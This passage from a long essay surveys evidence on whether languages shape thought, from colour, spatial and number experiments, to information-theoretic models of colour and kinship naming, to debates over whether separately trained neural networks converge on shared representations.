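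The evidence for an effect on memory is more consistent. Typically, an experimenter shows someone a colour, takes it away, and then asks which of two colours it was. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers do better in this task when one colour is green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in Berinmo, but not when only their English names differ. The paper explains this with a model in which people use a colour's category to fill in their fading memory of it. Someone who has forgotten the exact shade but remembers that it was green can rule out a blue, but not another green.

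Steven Pinker, a critic of Whorf, called such findings banal because two imperfect records of a colour are naturally better than one. But the findings are still differences in what people confuse, and such differences are one of the few ways to find out which categories someone uses.

### Shape and material

Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, treats most nouns the way English treats "wax" or "sand". Speakers count things by adding a word for the kind of unit, so the phrase for "one candle" literally means something like "one long thin wax". The anthropologist John Lucy predicted that Yucatec speakers would therefore pay more attention to material, and English speakers to shape. He showed people an object, such as a cardboard box, and asked whether a plastic box or a piece of cardboard was more like it. Yucatec speakers chose the same material about 61% of the time and English speakers about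 23%. In later work with Suzanne Gaskins, seven-year-olds in both groups favoured shape, and the difference appeared by about age nine.

Lucy's question has no right answer, so people may settle it by thinking about what they would call each thing. Li, Dunham and Carey tested this in 2009 with speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin. Japanese and Mandarin, like Yucatec, count with unit words. The groups differed when they extended a new word to other things, but not when they rated how much something was an object or a substance. None of the participants spoke Yucatec, but the results suggest that Lucy found a difference in how people approach an ambiguous task, and that speakers of different languages may have the same concepts of object and substance.

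In *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, Lee and Papafragou (2026) used a task with a right answer. They showed 48 English speakers and 47 Mandarin speakers a picture for a tenth of a second, then showed it again three seconds later with two vertical strips swapped. Both groups noticed the change more often in objects, such as a vase, than in substances, such as clay, and the size of this difference did not depend on language. In a separate experiment, they swapped two segments of a video, and speakers of both languages noticed this more in events with a natural end, such as dressing a teddy bear, than in events without one, such as patting it.

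The videos are a good test because speakers of the two languages describe them differently. In earlier work, English speakers described 91% of the events that had an endpoint with phrases that imply one, while Mandarin speakers described 54% of them with phrases that do not. The Mandarin speakers knew some English, which could have made the groups more alike, but Lee and Papafragou found that neither proficiency in English nor time abroad affected performance.

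### Left, right, uphill and downhill

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, use words for uphill and downhill to describe where things are on a table, where Dutch or English speakers would use left and right. Stephen Levinson and colleagues tested whether they also remember positions this way. A participant looked at a row of toy animals, turned around to face a second table, and rebuilt the row there. Suppose the animals first faced the participant's right, which was north. After the turn, the participant's right is south, so someone who remembers "right" will make the animals face south, and someone who remembers "north" will make them face left. Most Dutch speakers kept to their own left and right, and most Tzeltal speakers kept to the direction in the landscape. Researchers found similar matches between speech and memory in a range of other languages.

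Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that the groups also differed in their surroundings. The Tzeltal speakers lived on a mountainside and did the task within sight of it. Li and Gleitman tested American students and found that they too gave more answers based on their surroundings when they could see out of the window, or when a toy landmark stood on each table. Levinson's group replied that the students had been following an object on the table, which is different from keeping track of a direction across the landscape. To distinguish these two strategies, the group turned Dutch students by 90 degrees and found that they did not answer as Tzeltal speakers do. The group also tested Dutch students outdoors and found no effect of the view.

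The instruction to make the row "the same" is ambiguous, so Li and colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers tasks with a correct answer. They reported in 2011 that the speakers did at least as well when the answer depended on their own left and right as when it depended on the landscape. But that same year, Daniel Haun and colleagues found that Dutch children and children from a Hai‖om community in Namibia had trouble switching from their usual system to the other one, even when instructed to.

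Speakers of different languages differ in habit rather than in what they are able to think. This difference has replicated well, and it affects which details people remember. It is less certain that language causes the difference, because people in the same community share a landscape and a way of life as well as a language.

### Quantities without number words

The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that some speakers used the word linguists had translated as "one" for as many as six things when the experimenters reduced the number from ten. The experimenters then laid out spools of thread and asked 14 people to put down the same number of balloons. They did this almost perfectly while they could see the spools and match them one by one. When the spools were hidden, their answers were approximate, and the errors grew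 with the number.

Frank's team concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities, and that people can understand exact equality without them. Other studies support the first conclusion better than the second. Peter Gordon had already found errors with quantities above three, even when the objects were in view, and Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found such errors again in 2012. Everett and Madora suggested that people in the village Frank's team visited had taken part in earlier lessons with newly invented number words.

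Frank and colleagues also had English speakers do the tasks while repeating speech aloud. They could still match objects one by one, but otherwise made errors like those of the Pirahã. A non-verbal task that the researchers had made equally difficult for each person did not have this effect. Number is probably the clearest case of vocabulary giving people an ability they otherwise lack, and even here the words seem to add to a sense of approximate quantity that everybody has.

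### Blocking inner speech

In both the colour and the number experiments, people lost the benefit of their words when a second task occupied their inner speech. Universalists, who hold that the basic concepts are common to all people, take this as support. They argue that if rehearsing eight digits is enough to make a Russian speaker perform like an English speaker, then years of speaking Russian have not changed the underlying perception, and the person was just consulting a label. Winawer and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that a permanent change in visual processing should have persisted while people rehearsed the digits.

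This argument holds only if the second task blocks language and nothing else. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* questions this assumption, noting that drivers talking on the phone can be as impaired as drunk drivers. Rehearsing digits might likewise use up attention that the main task needs. The grid task in the Russian experiment was meant to control for this, and people found the grids and the digits equally easy when they did each task on its own.

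Other experiments had mixed results. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, found that rehearsing colour words reduced the effect of colour categories, but rehearsing digits did not. Kapelle and Flecken (2025), in *Perceiving colour through a language lens*, reviewed 72 papers on language and colour perception and found that a verbal task removed the effect more consistently when the main task relied on memory, or when people had to hold the words or digits in mind over several trials. In one study of people who spoke both Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one, the category effect appeared only while they were rehearsing Lithuanian, the opposite of what the usual account predicts.

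The review did not combine the effects into one estimate. Kapelle and Flecken note that samples in this field are small and that studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Both problems make the published effects look more reliable than they are.

Relativists reply that inner speech is part of ordinary thinking. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* argues that people can use words spontaneously, not just as a deliberate strategy. The psychologist Gary Lupyan has proposed that seeing something green activates the word "green", which then strengthens whatever the colour has in common with other greens. On this view, an experiment that blocks inner speech shows how people think without something they normally use. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) similarly argues that the influence of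 language depends on experience and context.

I think the relativists are right that a real effect can be easy to interrupt. But their reply makes the claim harder to test, because they can always blame the context when an experiment finds no effect. Studies of grammatical gender have the same difficulty. Earlier results depended heavily on the task and on whether the items were animals or objects, so *Feminine fox, not so feminine box* (Brand, Preininger and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit tests in three experiments with 4,621 people.

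Other evidence concerns how much ordinary thinking needs words. Xie and Alanwar review studies of people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, who can still do algebra and reason about what other people believe. Healthy adults who report little inner speech do worse than others at remembering words and judging rhymes, but equally well on other tasks. If relativists are right about the mechanism, native language should have a weaker effect on how these adults think about colour and space.

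### The same story in three languages

Xie and Alanwar also cite a brain-imaging experiment by Zaid Zada and colleagues (2025), in which native speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. The researchers used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, then trained a second model to predict brain activity from those numbers in speakers of one language. The second model also worked, to some extent, for people listening in another language, mainly in brain areas that respond to the meaning of a story, where one would expect agreement if the listeners shared concepts.

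This is good evidence that speakers of different languages process the content of a story in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that they divide the world into the same categories. The scanner took one image every two seconds, in which time listeners could hear several words, and each point in the image averaged the activity of a huge number of neurons. A predictor can also do better than chance while missing many differences. If most of the shared activity reflects who is speaking, where they are and whether something sad is happening, the listeners' concepts could still have different boundaries.

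The listeners were also all human, so the result can't show that a different kind of learner would agree with them. And the experiment did not single out the words on which the languages differ, such as the Mandarin and English words for uncles. A comparison of whole passages would probably not detect differences like these.

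## Surveys of how languages divide up the same domains

Researchers find differences like these by comparing vocabularies word by word. They have done this most thoroughly for colour, because they can show the same painted chips to people anywhere and record which chips each word covers.

### Colour terms

In the 1950s and 1960s many anthropologists thought that each language divided up colours arbitrarily. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued against this in *Basic Color Terms* (1969). They tested speakers of 20 languages, read descriptions of 78 more, and concluded that all of them draw on the same eleven basic categories, which English calls black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. They also proposed that languages add these categories in a partly fixed order. A language with only two basic terms has one for dark colours and one for light colours. A third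 term covers red, and terms for yellow, green and blue come before one for brown. Speakers often disagreed about where a category ended, but they chose similar colour chips as its best examples.

Critics objected that most of the speakers lived around San Francisco and also spoke English. Berlin and Kay then set up the World Color Survey. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, the survey covered 110 unwritten languages of pre-industrial societies, with an average of 24 speakers each. Interviewers showed people 330 colour chips, one at a time, and asked them to name the colour of each. In 2003 Kay and Terry Regier reported that the centres of the categories in different languages cluster far more than chance would predict. The number of categories and their boundaries vary more. Many of the languages have a single word for green and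 blue, while Russian has two basic terms for blue and more than eleven basic colour terms in total.

Speakers of the same language can also name colours differently. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania named only about half of 23 coloured tiles on average, and that each tile received about eight different names across the group. When one person used the same word for several tiles, those tiles fell within a single universal colour category 74% of the time. Some of these matches would happen by chance, because someone who names only a dozen tiles uses each word for just a few. Every speaker had words matching some, but not all, of the universal categories.

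### Many near-optimal ways to name colours

A language with few colour words is simple but leaves listeners unsure which colour a speaker means. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, propose that languages balance these two costs about as well as possible. In their model, a speaker has a slightly blurred impression M of a colour U and chooses a word W, and a listener uses the word to work out the colour. The best naming system is the one that minimises

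F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The first term is complexity, the number of bits the word preserves about the speaker's impression. I(W; U) is accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity.

A language with one colour word scores zero on both, and when β is 1 or less no system does better. As β rises, the best system has more categories, until every chip has its own word. The best systems for different values of β form a curve that no language can beat. Languages with three colour terms and languages with eleven can both lie on it.

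Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the 110 survey languages and American English all fall close to the curve. They chose the β that best suited each language and compared its actual categories with the optimal ones. On a measure where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18 for languages they had left out when fitting the model, compared with 0.47 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of colour terms. Adjusting only β for each language therefore predicts a good deal about where its colour boundaries fall.

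Other researchers have since supported the account. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, replicated the model. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, describe two surveys, made 40 years apart, of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. By the second survey, the language had gained finer colour terms and was still near the curve.

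But the model's categories depend partly on facts about people. It takes the distances between colours from CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception. It also needs an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from the naming data. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that Zaslavsky's team later found that word frequencies in English text worked equally well, while the statistics of colours in images worked less well. How often people mention a colour seems to matter more than how often it appears in the world.

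Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not determine where the boundary between blue and green falls. Human eyesight and the things people talk about could roughly determine it, even if languages still differed in how many colour boundaries they have. A learner with different eyes or different things to talk about could minimise the same formula and arrive at different categories. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that networks playing a colour game reach human-like trade-offs, which suggests that reaching them does not require human biology.

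### Kinship

Charles Kemp and Terry Regier applied the same idea to words for relatives in 2012. They measured complexity by the number of logical rules needed to define a language's kinship terms from simple parts such as "parent", "older" and "female". They measured imprecision by how uncertain a listener would be about which relative a speaker meant, giving more weight to relatives people mention often. Real kinship systems were close to the best possible trade-off between the two.

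Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, replace the count of rules with an information measure like the one for colours. They drop the blurred impression, because a speaker doesn't mistake an elder brother for a younger one. Suppose people talk equally often about elder brothers, younger brothers, elder sisters and younger sisters. Picking out one of the four takes 2 bits, which a naming system divides between what the word conveys and what the listener still has to guess:

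| Naming system | Conveyed by the word (complexity) | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| English: "brother", "sister" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Javanese: "elder brother", "elder sister", "younger sibling" | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Mandarin: a word for each | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Invented: one word for elder brothers and younger sisters, another for the rest | 1 bit | 1 bit |

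Every row adds up to 2 bits, so every system in the table is optimal, including the invented one. The same is true of all 15 ways to divide four kinds of sibling, provided that the listener knows how the speaker uses the words. Efficiency in this sense therefore can't explain why languages group brothers with brothers. For colours, the blurring explains why languages group similar shades, because a category made of scattered shades would lead listeners to make more errors.

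Kemp and Regier's measure counts against the invented system, since "male" is a shorter definition than "older and male, or younger and female". But it is shorter only because their list of simple parts includes "male". A speaker who grew up with the invented words would need the longer definition for "brother", as in Goodman's example of "grue". If people really do find sex, age and parenthood simpler, which is plausible, the result is still informative about human learners.

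The other input is how often people need to mention each relative. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik point out that the analyses they review assume the same needs for every language. Le and colleagues estimate needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother". English text rarely reveals whether "my brother" is older or younger, so they split that count evenly. If inheritance or politeness makes birth order important in one society, an efficient language there will have words for it. The theory then explains how words fit needs that come from culture.

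Vocabularies differ in which concepts they have words for, as well as in size. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023), which compares words for nine kinds of sibling in eight languages, makes this point about kinship in general. In the table above, Javanese has three basic sibling terms, more than English, but none of them means "brother".

The 37,370 kinship gaps that Khishigsuren and colleagues list for 699 languages come largely from inferences of this kind. For 566 languages, they used patterns collected by the anthropologist George Murdock, which record the distinctions a language makes but not its words. They also extracted kinship terms in 166 languages from Wiktionary and applied rules to infer what was missing. The gaps are good evidence that kinship boundaries vary widely, but their total has no natural scale because it also depends on which concepts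 are listed. Adding a concept that only one language names adds a gap for all the others.

### Shared meanings and shared contexts

Colour and kinship are small domains with a known set of things to name. Researchers have no equivalent of the 330 colour chips for the rest of the vocabulary, so they compare how words relate to each other.

For *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (2016), Youn, Sutton and colleagues looked up 22 concepts, such as "sun", "stone" and "lake", in dictionaries of 81 languages from around the world and recorded what else each translation meant. Lakhota *wí*, for example, means both "sun" and "moon", and Coast Tsimshian *gyemk* means both "sun" and "heat". They then built a network of these meanings, placing two meanings closer together the more often a single word covered both. The network had three clusters, one about water, one about solid materials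 such as stone, and one about earth, sky and time.

They then grouped the languages by region, by climate, by whether speakers lived inland or on a coast, and by whether the language had a written literature. The groups' networks resembled each other far more than chance would predict, and with rare exceptions differed no more than the networks of random groups of languages. In both inland and coastal languages, "sea" was closer to "salt" than either was to "sun".

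The resemblance is looser than "universal" suggests. Youn and colleagues arranged the meanings into one tree for the Americas and another for Oceania. For every three meanings, they compared which two were closest in each tree. The results differed about 56% of the time, compared with about 67% expected for randomly labelled trees. Small samples may explain much of that difference between the regions, because random groups of languages also differed a lot, but small samples also make a real effect of culture hard to detect.

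*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) found that culture influences what words mean. The study compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings computed from the contexts in which each word appears on Wikipedia. For each word, it took the 100 nearest neighbours in one language, translated them, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the word's own translation in the other language. The English word "beautiful" is close to "colourful" (a similarity of 0.55) and "delicate" (0.51), but the French translations of those two are much further from *beau* (0.22 and 0.20), so the alignment is low.

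Words for numbers, quantities, times and relatives aligned best. Individual number, time and kinship words, such as "daughter" and "aunt", scored between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12 each. Even two collections of English text had an average alignment of only 0.53, so the score for "dog" is closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

Thompson and colleagues found that languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, judged by 92 traits unrelated to language, even after controlling for distance and shared ancestry. The effect of culture disappeared when they switched to a measure based on words with several meanings, like the one Youn and colleagues used. The two papers therefore disagree mainly because they use different measures. Two languages can allow a word the same range of meanings but use those meanings in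 different proportions. Thompson and colleagues' original measure, based on the contexts in which words appear, was also better at predicting human ratings of how well words translate, though its correlation with ratings of Dutch and English pairs was only 0.33.

The high score for kinship is compatible with all those lexical gaps. Thompson and colleagues started from dictionary translations and compared their neighbours, a method that captures little about the boundaries of a word's meaning. "Aunt" can relate to "mother" and "daughter" in much the same way in two languages even if one of them uses the word only for a mother's sister.

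*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) compares relations between words across languages, including words that are distant in meaning. The study used Wikipedia in 35 languages, along with 38,500 essays that native speakers of those languages wrote in English for a language test. The essays answer the same 28 questions in the same language, so they needed no translation. In both collections, distances between words were more similar across languages within a cluster of related words than between clusters. For example, the distance between "earth" and "sun" tended to be more similar across languages than the distances between words for astronomy and words for religion. The difference in correlation was modest, at 0.058 for the essays and 0.038 for Wikipedia.

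Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words aligned better than abstract ones, as expected if the physical world shapes meanings. Thompson and colleagues had not found this. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger sample of words and their use of all distances instead of only the 100 nearest neighbours. Whether shared physical experience appears to make meanings more alike across languages therefore depends on which words researchers choose and how they compare them.

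### Basic vocabulary in 81 languages

Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They took the words from Wiktionary's versions of the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary, and fed them to two multilingual language models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. For each language, they measured how far apart the model placed every pair of concepts, then compared how similarly two languages ranked the pairs. Their dissimilarity score is 1 minus the rank correlation, so 0 means the same order and 1 means no relationship.

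They sorted the concepts into four groups and found the lowest dissimilarity for the one they call "socio-cultural" and the highest for "nature and motion". To check that this didn't depend on their own sorting, they repeated the analysis with 22 of the original 207 concepts in different groups, and again with only the concepts that both schemes sorted in the same way:

| Grouping | Model | Socio-cultural | Nature and motion |
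|---|---|---|---|
| Original | mBERT | .874 | .924 |
| Original | XLM-R-large | .922 | .977 |
| Alternative | mBERT | .883 | .921 |
| Alternative | XLM-R-large | .938 | .973 |
| Only where both agree | mBERT | .888 | .935 |
| Only where both agree | XLM-R-large | .938 | .977 |

The direction is the same in every row. It also held in about 90% of trials with equal numbers of concepts drawn from each group, though that check was run only on an older set of mBERT data.

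The socio-cultural group contains colours, numerals, words for time and properties such as "long" and "sharp", while kinship is in a separate "biological core" group with body parts. Comparing these groups therefore does not show that societies agree more about social life than about nature. The alternative grouping moves the numerals "one" to "four" to another group, and the difference between the two groups shrinks by about a quarter in mBERT and by over a third in XLM-R-large. It also moves other words, so the numerals may not account for all of the decrease.

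All the dissimilarity scores are also very high. A score of .874 is a correlation of about .13, and .977 is a correlation of about .02. Random relabelling of the concepts always gave even less agreement, so the languages do agree more than chance would predict. The high scores are more likely to come from the measuring method than from speakers of different languages having almost nothing in common in how they relate "water" to "river" or "hand" to "foot".

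One problem is that Wang and colleagues gave the models each word in isolation. A model that receives only "die" can't tell whether it is the English verb or the German article. A model also computes the same vector for "water" in English and Dutch, even if speakers of the two languages associate different things with the word. Shared spellings could make related languages look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues, who estimated relatedness from the forms of basic words, did find that more closely related languages were more similar in all four groups.

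The measurements also come from multilingual models, each trained on about a hundred languages in a single network. Two languages might therefore agree because the network handles them with the same components, or disagree because it learned one of them badly. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had identical vectors. They say it is not yet known whether the models match speakers' judgements. They predict that speakers will show the same contrast between the two groups, but nobody has tested this yet.

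### Thirteen dimensions and the climate

Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), a team from Beijing Normal University and Peking University, surveyed speakers directly for *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, published in *Nature Communications*. They chose 13 dimensions that brain research links to meaning. Seven concern the senses and movement (colour, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch and bodily action), and the other six are time, space, number, thought, emotion and social life.

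They first used word vectors from text in 53 languages, like those in Thompson and colleagues' comparison. Each of the 13 dimensions had a few anchor words, such as "red" and "blue" for colour. A word's position on a dimension was its average distance from those anchors, so "rose" became 13 numbers in each language. Two languages aligned well if their words had similar sets of numbers. The average correlation between languages was about .56 on this measure, compared with about .40 when the team used the whole vocabulary as anchors and about .32 when they used each word's nearest neighbours.

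The 13 dimensions also showed more agreement than nearly all of 10,000 random sets of 13. So agreement depends heavily on which aspects of meaning a researcher looks at, and these 13 seem to vary less than most.

The team then asked 253 speakers of eight languages to rate 207 basic words on the same dimensions. A pattern common to all the participants accounted for 65.78% of the variance, and differences between languages accounted for only 4.20%. This is much stronger evidence of agreement than any of Wang and colleagues' scores for the same kind of vocabulary. However, the ratings are coarse, so two people can agree that "green" has a lot to do with colour and little to do with taste, and still disagree about whether a turquoise chip is green.

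Fu and colleagues looked for causes of the remaining differences. In the text data, languages from similar climates had more similar profiles, even after controlling for distance, culture and linguistic history. Climate also predicted differences in the ratings, and the effect was significant for every dimension except number. But eight languages give only 28 pairs to compare, and climate correlates with diet, housing and much else.

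### Why number aligns better than natural kinds

Thompson and colleagues found the highest alignment for numbers and intermediate or low alignment for animals, plants and materials. Wang and colleagues' contrast is consistent with this. If the structure of the world makes learners converge, one might instead expect the best agreement on animals, plants and materials, because they exist whether or not anyone names them.

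Thompson and colleagues argue that number words align well across languages because they belong to a tight system. In languages that count in tens, "five" is related to "ten" just as *cinco* is to *diez*. Words for months and days of the week form similar systems, and words for close relatives differ along only a few lines, such as sex and generation. "Feather" has no comparable ties to words with related meanings. Danish numerals support this explanation. Some are based on twenties, so that the word for 70 comes from "three and a half times twenty", and these align less well with other languages than the rest do.

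The measure also gives higher scores to words in tightly organised systems, such as numbers, because it compares each word's neighbours. In the benchmark with two collections of English text, "thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" scored 0. Some of the low scores between languages must therefore be noise, although noise alone wouldn't make alignment higher between similar cultures.

Agreement between languages about number is ambiguous evidence for a shared world. Arithmetic is the same everywhere, and infants and many animals can tell approximate quantities apart. But words for exact numbers are an invention, and the Pirahã have none. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik note that linguists usually trace the popularity of base ten to fingers and toes. All the languages in Thompson and colleagues' main comparison have a Wikipedia edition, and their speakers mostly share a calendar and a way of writing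 numbers, so some of the agreement probably spread from one society to another.

Speakers in different places encounter different natural kinds. People in a desert and people on a coast, for example, meet different animals and use them differently. Thompson and colleagues found that animal words aligned better between cultures with similar ways of getting food. Wentworth's reply about snow covers some of these differences, but it applies less easily to dogs and feathers, which nearly everyone has seen.

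A better defence is that these comparisons measure what people write about a thing, and people can agree on which animals are dogs while writing very different things about them. Agreement can be very close where biologists have checked the boundaries directly. Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, distinguished 137 species and found that the local people had names for 136. Bird species have gaps between them, and the mathematics predicts a shared boundary where there are such gaps.

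The hunters, however, had seen and heard the birds. A model that learns only from text has to work out the boundaries from what people write, which varies with culture and climate.

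## Comparisons of separately trained networks

An image model trained only on photographs, by contrast, learns the shapes and colours of birds but nothing of what people write about them. If its representations of birds, cars and kitchens still relate to one another much as a text model's do, the photographs and text must have something in common that both models learned. That could be the structure of the world, or the habits of the people who took the photographs and wrote the text.

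### From universality to the Platonic hypothesis

Researchers began by comparing image models. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between to convert the first network's output into input for the second. The combined network still worked well, even when one half had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

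In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who were studying circuits in image models, used the term "universality" for the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in several networks but called the general claim speculative. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", individual units in a range of image models that respond to the same pattern.

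Huh and colleagues proposed that all networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they become more capable. They compared 78 image models with different designs, training goals and datasets. Models that did well on a standard set of vision tests arranged photographs in similar ways, while weak models varied more. The team then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the matching captions to text models. Text models that were better at predicting text arranged the captions more like the image models arranged the pictures.

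Huh and colleagues suggested three reasons why separately trained networks might develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that has to handle many tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which rules out many complicated ones. They also suggested that researchers may push models towards human-like representations by favouring designs that imitate human reasoning.

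"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument about idealised learners that track which events occur together. Such learners arrive at the same similarities from any kind of data, as long as each observation captures the event completely, which a caption never does. As a real example, the paper compares similarities between colours, computed from which colours appear near each other in images, with similarities from models trained on text. Both roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception.

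### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose two models each describe six things with a single number:

| | robin | sparrow | van | truck | uncle | aunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that two models share, averaged over all items. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so the score is 1 when *k* = 1. The second neighbours differ for all six items (the robin's is the van in model A and the uncle in model B), so the score is 0.5 when *k* = 2.

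Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. One first subtracts each model's average, which is 10.5 here, so that "robin" becomes −10.5 in both models. Multiplying the numbers for every pair of items then gives a table K of 36 products for each model. (With longer lists, one multiplies number by number and adds the results, as in the earlier toy example with "uncle" and "tractor".) The score measures how far the two tables have the same proportions:

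CKA = Σ(K_A × K_B) / √(ΣK_A² × ΣK_B²)

For these models, that is 40,602 / 161,202, or about 0.25. The two models form the same three pairs but place them differently, and they score 1, 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the measure.

Unrelated models score above zero on average on both measures. If a model's neighbours are random, the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. With six items, this is 0.2 for *k* = 1 and 0.4 for *k* = 2. CKA in this example also averages 0.2 over all ways of shuffling the items, so a score of 0.25 is barely better than chance.

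Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and *k* = 10, which gives a chance level of 10/1,023, or 0.0098. Their best image–text score was about 0.16. At that score, the image model and the text model share an average of about 1.6 of their ten neighbours for each picture, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

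### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers a network uses to represent each item. Even if two models produce pure noise, an item's product with itself is large, because every term in the sum is positive. Products between different items mix positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel out. Both models' tables of products therefore have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity. With *d* numbers for each of *n* items, pure noise scores about *d*/(*n* + *d*). For 1,024 items, that is 0.11 with 128 numbers per item, 0.5 with 1,024 and 0.89 with 8,192. Real networks use their dimensions unevenly, which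 lowers these figures, but wider networks still tend to score higher by chance.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the effect of either width or depth could look like convergence.

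Shuffling the captions corrects for both. Gröger and colleagues paired each picture with a random caption and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times to find the scores that arise when there is no relationship. They set a new zero point, *c*, at the level that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or to 0 if *s* was below *c*. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a zero point of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

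They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and text models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between a text model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. However, a version of CKA that considers only nearby items showed no alignment after the correction, so the distances to those neighbours did not match between models.

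Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because two models with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can differ in overall arrangement, as models A and B do.

### How near the neighbours are

In a set of 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the number of neighbours compared, *k*, at 10 and increased the number of pictures and captions. The score for one image model and one text model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of text models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When a set contains few cars, both kinds of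 model match a car with whatever other car there is, but when it contains many, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make for the text model.

When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1% of items, the scores stayed stable as the set grew. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original test had measured agreement at this coarse scale. They also compared 55 text models. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the upward trend, though the trend partly continued with tests closer to plain text prediction.

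Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They tested this with photographs from 1,000 labelled classes and long AI-written captions. For class averages, agreement between image and text models was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 between the least similar pair of image models. Within classes, agreement was 77–85% of the level between image models. This test therefore doesn't show a clearly larger gap within classes than between them, and the tests with growing comparison sets are better evidence for the conclusion.

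*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall at least partly to neighbourhoods becoming narrower as the set grows. But narrower neighbourhoods lower the score only when the models differ in their fine detail. The paper also compares copies of a small text model trained from different random starting points, and their scores hardly changed as the set grew from 256 items to 16,384. Over the same range, the median score for image–text pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

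### The dispute over global agreement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the claim that agreement is only local. It points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared the neighbour score, which is local and ignores distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them.

You and colleagues therefore used a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they linked all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that each pair of models shared. After correction by shuffling, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

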